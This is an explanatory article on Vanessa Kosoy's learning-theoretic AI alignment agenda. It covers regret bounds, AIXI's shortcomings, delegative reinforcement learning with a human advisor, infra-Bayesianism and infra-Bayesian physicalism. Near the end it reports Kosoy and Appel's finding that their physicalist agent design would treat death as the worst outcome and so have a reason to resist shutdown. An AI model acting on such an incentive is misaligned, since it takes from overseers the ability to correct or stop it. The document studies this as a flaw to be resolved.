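# Vanessa Kosoy's writing on the learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment

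## The research programme and the problems it starts from

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Vanessa Kosoy founded it and has developed it mostly in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that publish much of the field's theoretical work. The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy hopes such a theory would let researchers write down a design for an AI and prove, under stated assumptions, that it is aligned. The name comes from statistical and computational learning theory, the mathematics of when a learner can succeed and how much data it needs.

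Before working on AI alignment, Kosoy earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and had a long career in the software industry, mostly in computer vision. Kosoy told Petillo in an interview that the alignment work began in spare time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study existential risk from AI, then began funding it, and support from the Long-Term Future Fund later made it a full-time job. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate by April 2019, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), and still held that position when Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy for the podcast AXRP.

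A more recent LessWrong profile lists three roles for Kosoy: research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER, and doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel. The research is the same in all three. CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is tiny. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing. ALTER, an Israeli research and advocacy organisation, has received $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning-theoretic work, according to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*.

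Kosoy first set out the agenda in 2018. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses are all somewhat wrong, followed on 26 August 2020 in a sequence of posts written with Alexander Appel. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which drops the assumption that the agent has a special place in the universe, followed on 30 November 2021, and an updated overview of the agenda appeared on 19 April 2023. Since then the work has shifted towards formal papers and teaching: a master's thesis on infra-Bayesian bandits in May 2024, video lectures that October, and papers in April and June 2025.

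### The case for theory

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) gives the fullest statement of why alignment should need a theory of agents. Kosoy concedes that a proof that an AI design is aligned would not bring certainty, but it would confine the doubt to the model's assumptions, where people can examine it. Without a proof, the doubt is spread over a long chain of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or may hide an unstated assumption. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Somebody still has to check that the real system matches the model, and for an AI that may require physics or cognitive science as well as mathematics.

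In Kosoy's view, experiments alone are insufficient because they do not show how their results extrapolate to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms. This limitation matters particularly for alignment. Kosoy told Petillo that building an AI that does no harm is not enough, since a program that does nothing meets that standard. People will need AI strong enough to defend them against dangerous AI, she argued, and such a system would have to plan far outside its training data.

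People often ask Kosoy what some abstract subproblem has to do with alignment. Kosoy replies that any aspect of intelligent agency nobody understands poses a dilemma. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If an AI has it and nobody knows why or how, the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make developers miss it. This second claim depends on the target being small, so someone who thinks ordinary training lands near human values anyway has little reason to accept it.

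Another problem is the gap between the theory and the AI that companies build. Modern systems use deep learning, but Kosoy says the programme doesn't centre on it because no one has a good mathematical account of why it works. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn the kind of hypotheses that researchers in the programme are looking for. In 2023, Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time.

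### Agents, regret and AIXI

The agenda starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts, observes the result, and receives a reward. A policy is a rule that takes everything seen so far and returns the next action (or probabilities over actions). *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird with three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability unknown to the bird. The bird has to try levers to find out which is good, but it can expect fewer seeds each time it tries a bad one.

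Regret is the expected reward of the best policy for the actual environment minus the expected reward of the policy the agent follows. If the best lever gives a reward nine times in ten and the bird settles for one that gives a reward five times in ten, its regret grows by 0.4 on every step. The agent has learned successfully when its total regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A regret bound is a theorem that limits regret in every environment of a hypothesis class, the set of environments the agent considers possible.

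A prior assigns each hypothesis in the class a weight before any evidence comes in. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior.

AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, takes this approach to its limit. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment. Its prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can generate, a formal version of Occam's razor. AIXI updates on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Few definitions of ideal intelligence are as concise, but Kosoy organises the foundational part of the agenda around five problems with it.

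### What AIXI leaves unsolved

The first problem is that AIXI is uncomputable, so nothing can run it. Limiting the resources of the programs in its prior usually gives agents that are computable but still far too slow to be practical. Efficient algorithms exist for environments with a small number of states, but the real world has far more, since a scene with *n* objects that can each be in *m* conditions already has *m*ⁿ states. These algorithms also need every mistake to be reversible. Without that assumption, just approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard even for a handful of simple hypotheses, which means that no fast general method is known or expected.

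Most of the effort has gone into the problem that AIXI does well on average over its prior but has no guarantee for any particular environment. People live in one universe, so a good average over imaginary ones is little help if the agent fails in this one. Kosoy also points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. This hints that intelligence involves some guarantee of competence well beyond the circumstances that produced it.

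Regret bounds are the natural form for such a guarantee, but traps rule them out. A trap is an irreversible transition after which good outcomes are impossible. Suppose there are two environments and two actions, A and B. In environment 1, choosing A on the first step gives a reward of −1 on every later step, and choosing B gives +1. In environment 2 the rewards are swapped. If a policy chooses A with probability *p*, it earns an average of 1 − 2*p* per step in environment 1, where the best policy earns 1, so its regret is 2*p* per step. In environment 2 its regret is 2(1 − *p*) per step. The two regrets add up to 2 for any *p*, so at least one of them is 1 or more. More time does not help, because the first action determines every later reward. AIXI's hypothesis class contains both environments and infinitely many pairs like them.

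Banning traps is not enough either, as Kosoy shows with the example of a password. An agent at a terminal types a string of 20 binary digits. The right string opens a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there. A wrong one clears the terminal, and the agent may try again as often as it likes, so nothing is irreversible. The environment also has a short description, little more than the 20 digits. An agent that knew the password could reach the reward in 20 steps from a blank terminal and in at most 39 from any partly typed string.

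Ideally, the regret bound would grow only modestly with the length of the description and the time needed to get around. But there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible passwords, and a failed guess reveals only that one string was wrong. An agent that never repeats a guess needs 524,288 of them on average, or about 10.5 million keystrokes, before its first reward. Ten more digits would make the description only ten bits longer but the search about a thousand times longer, so no such bound can hold. Kosoy attributes the problem to the definition of regret, not to the agent. The password is pure noise that no agent could infer, so a better definition would treat it like a coin flip and measure the agent only on the structure it could have learned.

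Nonrealizability, where the true environment is not in the agent's hypothesis class, is a deeper problem. An agent can use only the hypotheses it has the computing power for, and the world is more complicated than any of them, partly because it contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob does the same with Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Even AIXI has this problem, since an environment containing a second AIXI is uncomputable and therefore outside its hypothesis class. An earlier proposal by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein avoids the infinite loop by giving agents access to a special oracle, but every agent has to use the same one, as if a single designer had built them all. Kosoy and Appel's answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in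 the set.

The remaining three problems concern what an agent is, more than how well it learns. AIXI's reward depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they will never see, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria. One could replace the real goal with its expected value given the observations:

U′(d) = E[U(x) | d]

Here *x* is the state of the world, *d* is everything the agent has observed, and U is the real goal. The expectation mixes many possible universes, so a guarantee about U′ may not hold for U in the actual universe. Different agents also have different observations, with no natural common prior over them. This leaves no way to say that two agents have the same goals, and an alignment theory needs one.

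AIXI also applies Occam's razor to the wrong thing. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple. AIXI's prior instead measures the simplicity of the rule that turns the agent's actions into its observations, which is like preferring the theory that most briefly predicts the colours on one person's retina. Kosoy calls this built-in assumption that the agent's inputs and outputs are special "Cartesian privilege", and infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to remove it.

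Lastly, AIXI defines an ideal agent but does not help researchers recognise an actual one. An AI must be able to treat humans as agents with goals before it can learn their values, and researchers would like to know when training has produced an agent by accident. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring any policy by its expected reward under Solomonoff's prior, but the score depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and the goal must be given in advance. Inferring the goal from behaviour is difficult because every policy is perfect according to some utility function, namely one that rewards following exactly that policy. Kosoy disagrees with Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who concluded from arguments of this type that behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's goals.

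### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's early work was mostly about traps. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that learning theorists usually avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and compare the agent, in each episode, only with the best play from its current position, so that a disaster in one episode does not count as a loss in the next. By that standard, an algorithm can fall into every trap it meets and still have a good regret bound, so the bound is no use for tasks such as surgery or flying a spaceship. Extreme caution also fails, because an agent that gives some credence to the hypothesis that lifting its left arm sends it to hell will never lift the arm, and so will never learn that the hypothesis is false. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia", and *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement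 Learning* introduced an advisor to solve both problems.

That version needed a strong advisor, one more likely to take the optimal action than any other. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, let the agent see its reward directly and could then ask for much less. In the 2019 paper an advisor counts as sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that destroys long-run value;
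- it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.

On each step the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor, who acts while the agent watches. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the environment and the advisor's habits. The algorithm draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it over a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current situation. If so, the action is safe, because one of those hypotheses is true and a sane advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates. The algorithm permanently discards hypotheses whose probability drops below a threshold.

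In the example with actions A and B, the agent's hypotheses disagree about which action a sane advisor would take, so the agent delegates the first move. The advisor picks the good action, and the agent learns which environment it is in without having to try the bad action. In general, the agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor would do, so each delegation yields evidence and the agent does not need many.

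Kosoy proves a bound that depends on the discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Total regret grows no faster than the horizon to the power 3/4, and, with high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than the horizon to the power 1/4. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the limit on average loss per step falls to a tenth and the limit on delegations rises tenfold. The agent can end up performing far better than its advisor. Where every action is safe, as with the bird's levers, an advisor that chooses at random counts as sane, and the agent still converges on the best lever.

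The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Its worst-case bound scales badly, growing slightly faster than the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With a billion hypotheses, ignoring constant factors, the bound is vacuous until the horizon exceeds roughly 10⁵⁴ steps.

The advisor raises a harder problem, because a person may act sanely alone and still be unable to take over sensibly from an AI that is halfway through building a nuclear reactor. Kosoy acknowledged this after a discussion with Jessica Taylor in 2018 and suggested that the advisor keep a written diary of its reasoning. Because the agent imitates the advisor, it would have to keep a diary too, and so would explain the reactor before building it. Kosoy offered no formal analysis of the idea at the time. The proof also requires one of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly right about both the advisor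 and the world.

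## Infra-Bayesianism: learning and deciding when no hypothesis is exactly right

Nonrealizability can make even a simple learner fail, as Brittany Gelb shows in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. A learner watches a series of coin flips and assumes they are independent, with some unknown bias. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it uses Laplace's rule of succession to give heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next flip. But the series is one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads and gives another head a probability of 2/3, just before a run of 32 tails. More data does not help, because each run is twice as long as the one before.

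Kosoy's early answer was the incomplete model, a hypothesis that describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, "every other bit is 0" is an incomplete model of an infinite sequence of bits. It is represented by the set of all probability distributions that make those bits certain to be 0. The remaining bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could predict. In *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, Kosoy took a countable list of such properties and built a forecaster whose predictions converge to every property on the list that the actual sequence has.

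Unlike a forecaster, an agent has to act as well as predict. In 2020 Appel tried to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short post. The mathematics did not work out as planned, and Kosoy then found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases. After five months the short post had become a sequence. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel typed it up and fleshed out the proofs, but almost all the ideas and theorems came from Kosoy.

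### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. If there are only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval, such as a probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.45. Economists already used such sets under the name "imprecise probability". Kosoy told Filan that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was connecting these sets with reinforcement learning.

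A policy has no single expected utility under a credal set, so the agent follows the maximin rule and chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility over the distributions in the set is highest. Murphy, the adversary who picks the worst distribution, is a metaphor for this minimum. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least this minimum.

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses, each with its own credal set, and a prior over them. The value of a policy is the weighted average of its worst cases:

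V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · min { E[U | π, μ] : μ in Cᵢ }

Here wᵢ is the prior weight of hypothesis *i*, Cᵢ is its credal set, and U is utility. Murphy chooses the worst distribution in each credal set but cannot change the weights.

Gelb shows how this can protect an agent from a bookmaker. There are two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The bookmaker knows the right answers, can predict the agent's, and chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who treats the choice of question as unrelated to its own mistakes expects to gain five cents a bet, so it accepts. But it is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the bookmaker asks one that it gets wrong, so it loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent can make no assumption about how the bookmaker chooses. Every way of betting then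 loses money in the worst case, so the agent declines.

### Why updating needs a constant

Maximin over credal sets runs into trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone draws one ball. Let *q* be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − *q*. The agent can choose one of two bets, each of which pays 1 if it wins:

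- "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, whatever *q* is.
- "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − *q*, which could be as low as 1/3.

The agent prefers "black or yellow", then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the probability of black becomes *q*/(1/3 + *q*), which could be 0. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *q*), which is at least 1/3, so the agent now prefers "red or yellow".

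This is inconsistent, because both bets win if the ball is yellow. Someone could exploit it by giving the agent "red or yellow" and charging a small fee to swap it for "black or yellow". If the ball isn't yellow, the agent will pay a second fee to swap back. If it is yellow, the two bets pay the same. The agent always ends up with its original bet's payout, minus the fees.

Part of the problem is that Bayes' rule rescales each distribution to sum to 1, which discards how likely that distribution made the observation. Leaving out the rescaling is not enough, because black would have a weight between 0 and 2/3 and red a weight of 1/3, so the worst cases would still be 0 for black and 1/3 for red. The agent also has to keep track of what it would have won on yellow. Black looks worthless when *q* is 0, but the ball then had a two-thirds chance of being yellow, which would have won the bet.

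An infradistribution stores this missing information. It is a set Ψ of pairs (*m*, *b*), where *m* gives each outcome a weight and *b* is a constant, zero or more, that records expected utility from possibilities the agent has since ruled out. The weights need not sum to 1. The value of a payoff function *f* is:

E[*f*] = min { Σₓ *m*(*x*)*f*(*x*) + *b* : (*m*, *b*) in Ψ }

The set must be closed and convex and meet some technical conditions. One of these ensures that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. In an ordinary credal set, the weights always sum to 1 and the constant is always 0.

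To update, the agent removes the outcomes it has ruled out from *m* and adds the utility it expected from them to *b*. After the agent learns "not yellow", red has weight 1/3, black has weight *q*, and *b* is 2/3 − *q*.

| Bet | Value for a given *q* | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | *q* + (2/3 − *q*) = 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 + (2/3 − *q*) = 1 − *q* | 1/3 |

These are the values from before the draw, so the agent keeps its preference. A final step restores the scale by subtracting the same amount from every option's value and dividing by the same positive number, so it can never change a ranking. In this example, it leaves the values unchanged.

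The drawback of consistency is that the agent's beliefs, unlike a Bayesian's probabilities, depend on its goals and on what it would have done in situations that never arose.

Kosoy told Filan that a more elegant way to think about an infradistribution is as a rule that gives every payoff function an expected value. With ordinary probabilities the rule is linear, so half of one bet plus half of another is worth the average of the two. An infra-Bayesian agent may value the combination above that average. In the urn example, a bet on black alone or yellow alone has a worst-case expected value of 0, but half of each guarantees an expected 1/3.

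### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, the agent should take both boxes because their contents are already settled, but agents who do so leave with $1,000.

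Kosoy treats the problem as a case of nonrealizability, like that of Alice and Bob. The agent cannot model the predictor exactly, but its hypothesis can leave the prediction open. This alone leads the agent to wrongly take both boxes, because the worst case is $1,000 for taking both and nothing for taking one. Kosoy and Appel therefore add the "Nirvana trick", in which a false prediction leads to unlimited reward.

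| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | unlimited |
| Agent takes both | unlimited | 1,000 |

Murphy picks the lower number in each row, which is always the one for a correct prediction. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box. Since the predictor is never wrong, nothing the agent sees conflicts with the hypothesis.

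Kosoy told Filan that unlimited reward began as a hack. It later turned out to follow from letting an empty credal set stand for an impossible event, because the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

Few readers got far enough into the original posts to appreciate this. One reviewer called the sequence a favourite from that year's work on the foundations of agency, "without actually understanding it". In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Its authors now recommend that newcomers start with Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* rather than the 2020 sequence, whose notation is out of date.

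Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (December 2025) replaces unlimited reward with a contradiction. Gelb's agent minimises its worst-case expected loss. The probabilities in its model can sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a contradiction. Each state of the model includes the policy that the predictor expects, and if the agent does something else, the total probability falls to 0. A contradiction adds no loss, so Murphy has no reason to choose it. If an agent with this model among its hypotheses plays repeatedly and has low regret, it must converge on taking one box.

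The same method works on problems where other decision theories fail. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay. So does one that follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcomes one would expect after learning that it was taken. Gelb's agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

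In another puzzle, a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict the owner's choice sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. An agent following evidential decision theory pays, since paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Gelb's agent refuses. A policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing.

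The method fails on one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take just that box after seeing it full. Murphy can choose the case where the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and so leaves the large one empty. The agent then never sees the large box full, so it can't prove the prediction wrong. It learns to expect an empty box, though the right policy would have earned $1,000,000.

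Gelb proves that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the long run if the problem satisfies a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. The condition holds if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. The agent then occasionally sees a full box, and with enough repetitions it learns to take one box.

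### Regret against a guarantee

Ordinary regret compares an agent with the best policy for its actual environment. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis covers many environments, so Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare the agent with what the hypothesis guarantees. Let *f*(*a*) be the worst-case expected reward of action *a* under hypothesis M. The regret over T rounds is:

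Reg = max { T · maxₐ *f*(*a*) − E[total reward in θ] : θ consistent with M }

The environment θ may change its behaviour in response to the agent, as long as it stays within the limits M sets. Suppose M allows lever A to pay between 0.4 and 0.7 on average and lever B between 0.3 and 0.9. The guaranteed value is 0.4, so an agent that earns 0.4 a round has no regret under M, even if lever B is paying 0.9. But several hypotheses can be true at once. If the agent's class also contains the true hypothesis that B pays at least 0.8, low regret under that hypothesis requires earning about 0.8 a round. How much the agent gains from a favourable environment therefore depends on how precise its true hypotheses are.

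In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proves regret bounds for repeated choices between "arms", like the levers. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes, and an adversary picks a distribution from it every round. The main results concern hypotheses loosely similar to those of linear bandits, a standard problem in which an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its features. Kosoy's algorithm builds on a classical method that always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, so the agent either does well or learns from its mistake. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, so the bound on average regret per round halves when T quadruples. The bound also grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy reduced this to the dimension itself, a hundredfold improvement for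 a class with 100 dimensions.

Their paper covers much more than bandits, since a single "action" can be a policy for a whole episode. The algorithm estimates how the environment behaves by imitating a prediction market. It then picks actions that either earn nearly as much as promised or help tell the remaining hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds determine which classes allow regret to grow more slowly than T by some fixed power of T, though the bounds do not match.

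For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, the regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3) in earlier work. The new bound is lower once T is large enough. With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that takes about 500 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The same hypothesis applies in each episode, whatever happened before, so the theorem does not cover permanent traps.

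Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) returns to prediction, with a learner that can name several possible labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and none that the true hypothesis rules out, so the learner cannot succeed by naming every label. Kosoy proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the hypothesis class.

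Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could match its √T regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) defines a learner as efficient only if its running time is polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description, and its regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

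Readers of the 2020 introduction asked why anyone would plan for the worst, when the worst might be a stroke or a meteor in the next few seconds. The authors replied that Murphy picks the worst outcome only within each hypothesis. Suppose an agent gives 95% of its prior to an ordinary betting game and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the 5% hypothesis, Murphy sends a fatal meteor whatever the agent does, so every policy loses the same amount and the agent plays as if it were certain it was in the betting game.

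One reader pointed out that a meteor doesn't make everything equally pointless, since there would still be time for tearful goodbyes. The authors agreed that this could affect the choice, but only if the goodbyes barely hurt the agent's results in the ordinary game, as with a call to one's parents. They also conceded that an agent with no estimate of the meteor's probability would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. The defence therefore depends on a sensible prior, with most of its weight on hypotheses that limit Murphy tightly, and the theory does not supply one.

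Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence for the Alignment Newsletter, saw no reason the agent had to consider the worst case rather than the best case. Kosoy answered that only the worst case gives a guarantee: if the true environment satisfies one of the hypotheses in a learnable class, the agent eventually gets at least the payoff that hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want can take this form, and has since conjectured axioms that would single out the maximin rule. This is a good reason to use maximin if one wants guarantees, as Kosoy does, but a weaker one for someone who would accept more risk for a better average.

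In two posts from February 2023, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi argued that infra-Bayesian guarantees add little to what classical learning theory already offers. This seems right for simple bandits. Classical algorithms can handle rewards that change arbitrarily from round to round, and their regret against the best single arm in hindsight also grows as √T. An agent that nearly matches that arm also earns nearly the best reward that any arm guarantees.

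Appel and Kosoy point to a family of environments in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Their own bound, on regret against the maximin value, avoids this exponential growth. Another classical approach allows for a wrong model by adding an error term to the bound, but it usually needs the model to be roughly right in every state, and realistic models tend to be badly wrong in some states.

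Readers of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a 2022 explainer, had similar doubts and asked what advantage infra-Bayesianism has outside puzzles like Newcomb's. The main answer was that it handles nonrealizability. On the puzzles themselves, Kosoy has argued that an infra-Bayesian agent should need far fewer attempts to find the right policy than trial and error would, because its hypotheses share the structure of the problem. Kosoy called this likely but did not offer a proof.

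## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the alignment proposal built on it

An infra-Bayesian agent can cope with a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses, but those hypotheses are still about its own actions and observations. Kosoy gave an example of the problem this causes in Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black, and the AI has to take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all its pixels are black. That exception is simple to add to a theory about pixels, so Occam's razor hardly counts against it. In a theory about particles, it would be very complicated, because a law of nature would have to single out one camera.

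Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids this Cartesian privilege by using hypotheses that describe the universe from the outside. The agent finds itself in the description by looking for its own program. If the universe runs that program on some input, the agent exists there and observes that input. The theory therefore needs a precise account of what it means for a universe to run a program.

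### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of all the programs the agent considers and the physical state of the universe. The agent can't run every program, so it is unsure of many outputs, just as a person is unsure of the hundredth digit of pi. The physical state is the whole history of the universe, described in whatever terms the hypothesis treats as basic, such as particles or fields. The belief is a set of distributions, much like a credal set, except that the probabilities in each distribution may sum to less than 1.

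Beliefs about the physical world and beliefs about what programs output are usually linked. For example, someone who runs a program on a laptop expects the screen to show the program's output, whatever that turns out to be. The bridge transform uses such links to determine which computations the universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

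In a toy example, the physical universe is a single lamp, and an agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. Under the "copy" hypothesis, the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. Under the "ignore" hypothesis, the lamp is always off.

The transform adds to each pair of output *y* and lamp state *x* a set α of the outputs that the physical world does not rule out. If α is {0, 1}, nothing in the world depends on the output, so the program is not running. If α contains only *y*, the world rules out the other output, so the program is running. In this simple case, the transform allows a combination of *y*, *x* and α if *y* is in α and the hypothesis allows *x* together with every output in α.

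| Hypothesis | Allowed pairs | Program not running | Program running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | (0, off), (1, on) | ruled out | allowed |
| Ignore | (0, off), (1, off) | allowed | allowed |

If the lamp is dark under "copy", the program must be running, because α = {0, 1} would require the pair (1, off), which the hypothesis forbids. Under "ignore", the program may or may not be running.

In an intermediate case, the lamp comes on with probability 0.7 if the program's output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the program is then running with probability at least equal to the distance between the two distributions, which here is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

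All this depends on the agent being uncertain about the output in the infra-Bayesian sense. If the agent is sure that the output is 0 and the lamp is off, the only allowed pair is (0, off). The set α = {0, 1} then fails the test, and the program counts as running even though the lamp is unrelated to it. Giving each output a probability of exactly one half doesn't fix this, because the full test also covers the case where every output inside α is changed to 1. That change would give (1, off) a probability of 1, but the hypothesis allows it only one half. With ordinary probabilities, then, more or less every program counts as running, and Kosoy's example is that the universe is always running 2 + 2.

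The agent finds itself by applying the test to its own program. In the example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the case where its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand with the case where it raises the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

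The test shows whether a computation runs but not how many times. Kosoy defends this by asking how many copies of an AI there are on a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. There seems to be no good way to separate one copy from two, so the theory doesn't count copies.

### Goals and the monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's goals are about computations. Its loss L(*y*, α), which it tries to keep low, depends on what programs output and on which of them the universe runs. An agent that wanted diamonds, for example, would care about computations that simulate the physics in which "diamond" has a definition. This lets it value things it will never observe. It also makes it easy to say when two agents have the same goal, since all physicalist agents have loss functions of the same form. The loss of a policy π is its worst-case expected loss:

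Loss(π) = max { E[L(*y*, α)] : allowed by the bridge transform, with the agent's program following π }

The agent picks the policy for which this is lowest. It takes responsibility only for what its program does on histories that really happened. Otherwise it would also be responsible for what copies of itself with fake memories do, and an agent cannot learn if it cannot trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative.

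"Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" proves that the bridge transform leaves the agent's original beliefs about outputs and physics intact. It also proves that the physicalist calculation gives the same expected loss as the ordinary one when the agent is cleanly separated from its environment and the environment does not simulate it. But it gives no regret bounds, so nothing yet shows that a physicalist agent would learn.

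The lamp example also shows the theory's most awkward consequence. Suppose a good program gives a loss of 0 if it runs and 10 if it doesn't, and a bad program gives the reverse.

| | Worst loss under "copy" | Worst loss under "ignore" |
|---|---|---|
| Good program | 0 | 10 |
| Bad program | 10 | 10 |

The agent will go to some trouble to get the good program running, but it will do nothing to stop the bad one. The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, so Murphy can always assume that the bad program is running somewhere. In general, the agent behaves as if its loss were

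L*(*y*, α) = max { L(*y*, β) : β is part of α and contains *y* }

A smaller α means the universe settles more facts about computations. It also leaves fewer sets β to choose from, so L* can only stay the same or fall. This is the monotonicity principle, under which the agent cannot count the running of any computation as bad.

Kosoy and Appel made the transform one-sided because a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further computations. They wanted a more detailed description to narrow the possibilities and never add new ones.

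This has serious drawbacks. For a selfish physicalist agent, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself can never do harm. Kosoy and Appel note that this gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and creating a separate world full of misery is never worse than creating nothing. Most people, however, think creating someone who will only suffer is bad, and they can easily imagine worlds worse than an empty one.

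In 2021 Kosoy and Appel suggested several possible resolutions: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be wrong, or people may have to accept the odd conclusion. They also argued that an AI with this flaw might do little damage in practice. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, but if it faced that choice, things would already have gone badly wrong. They admitted that they might have overlooked other failures.

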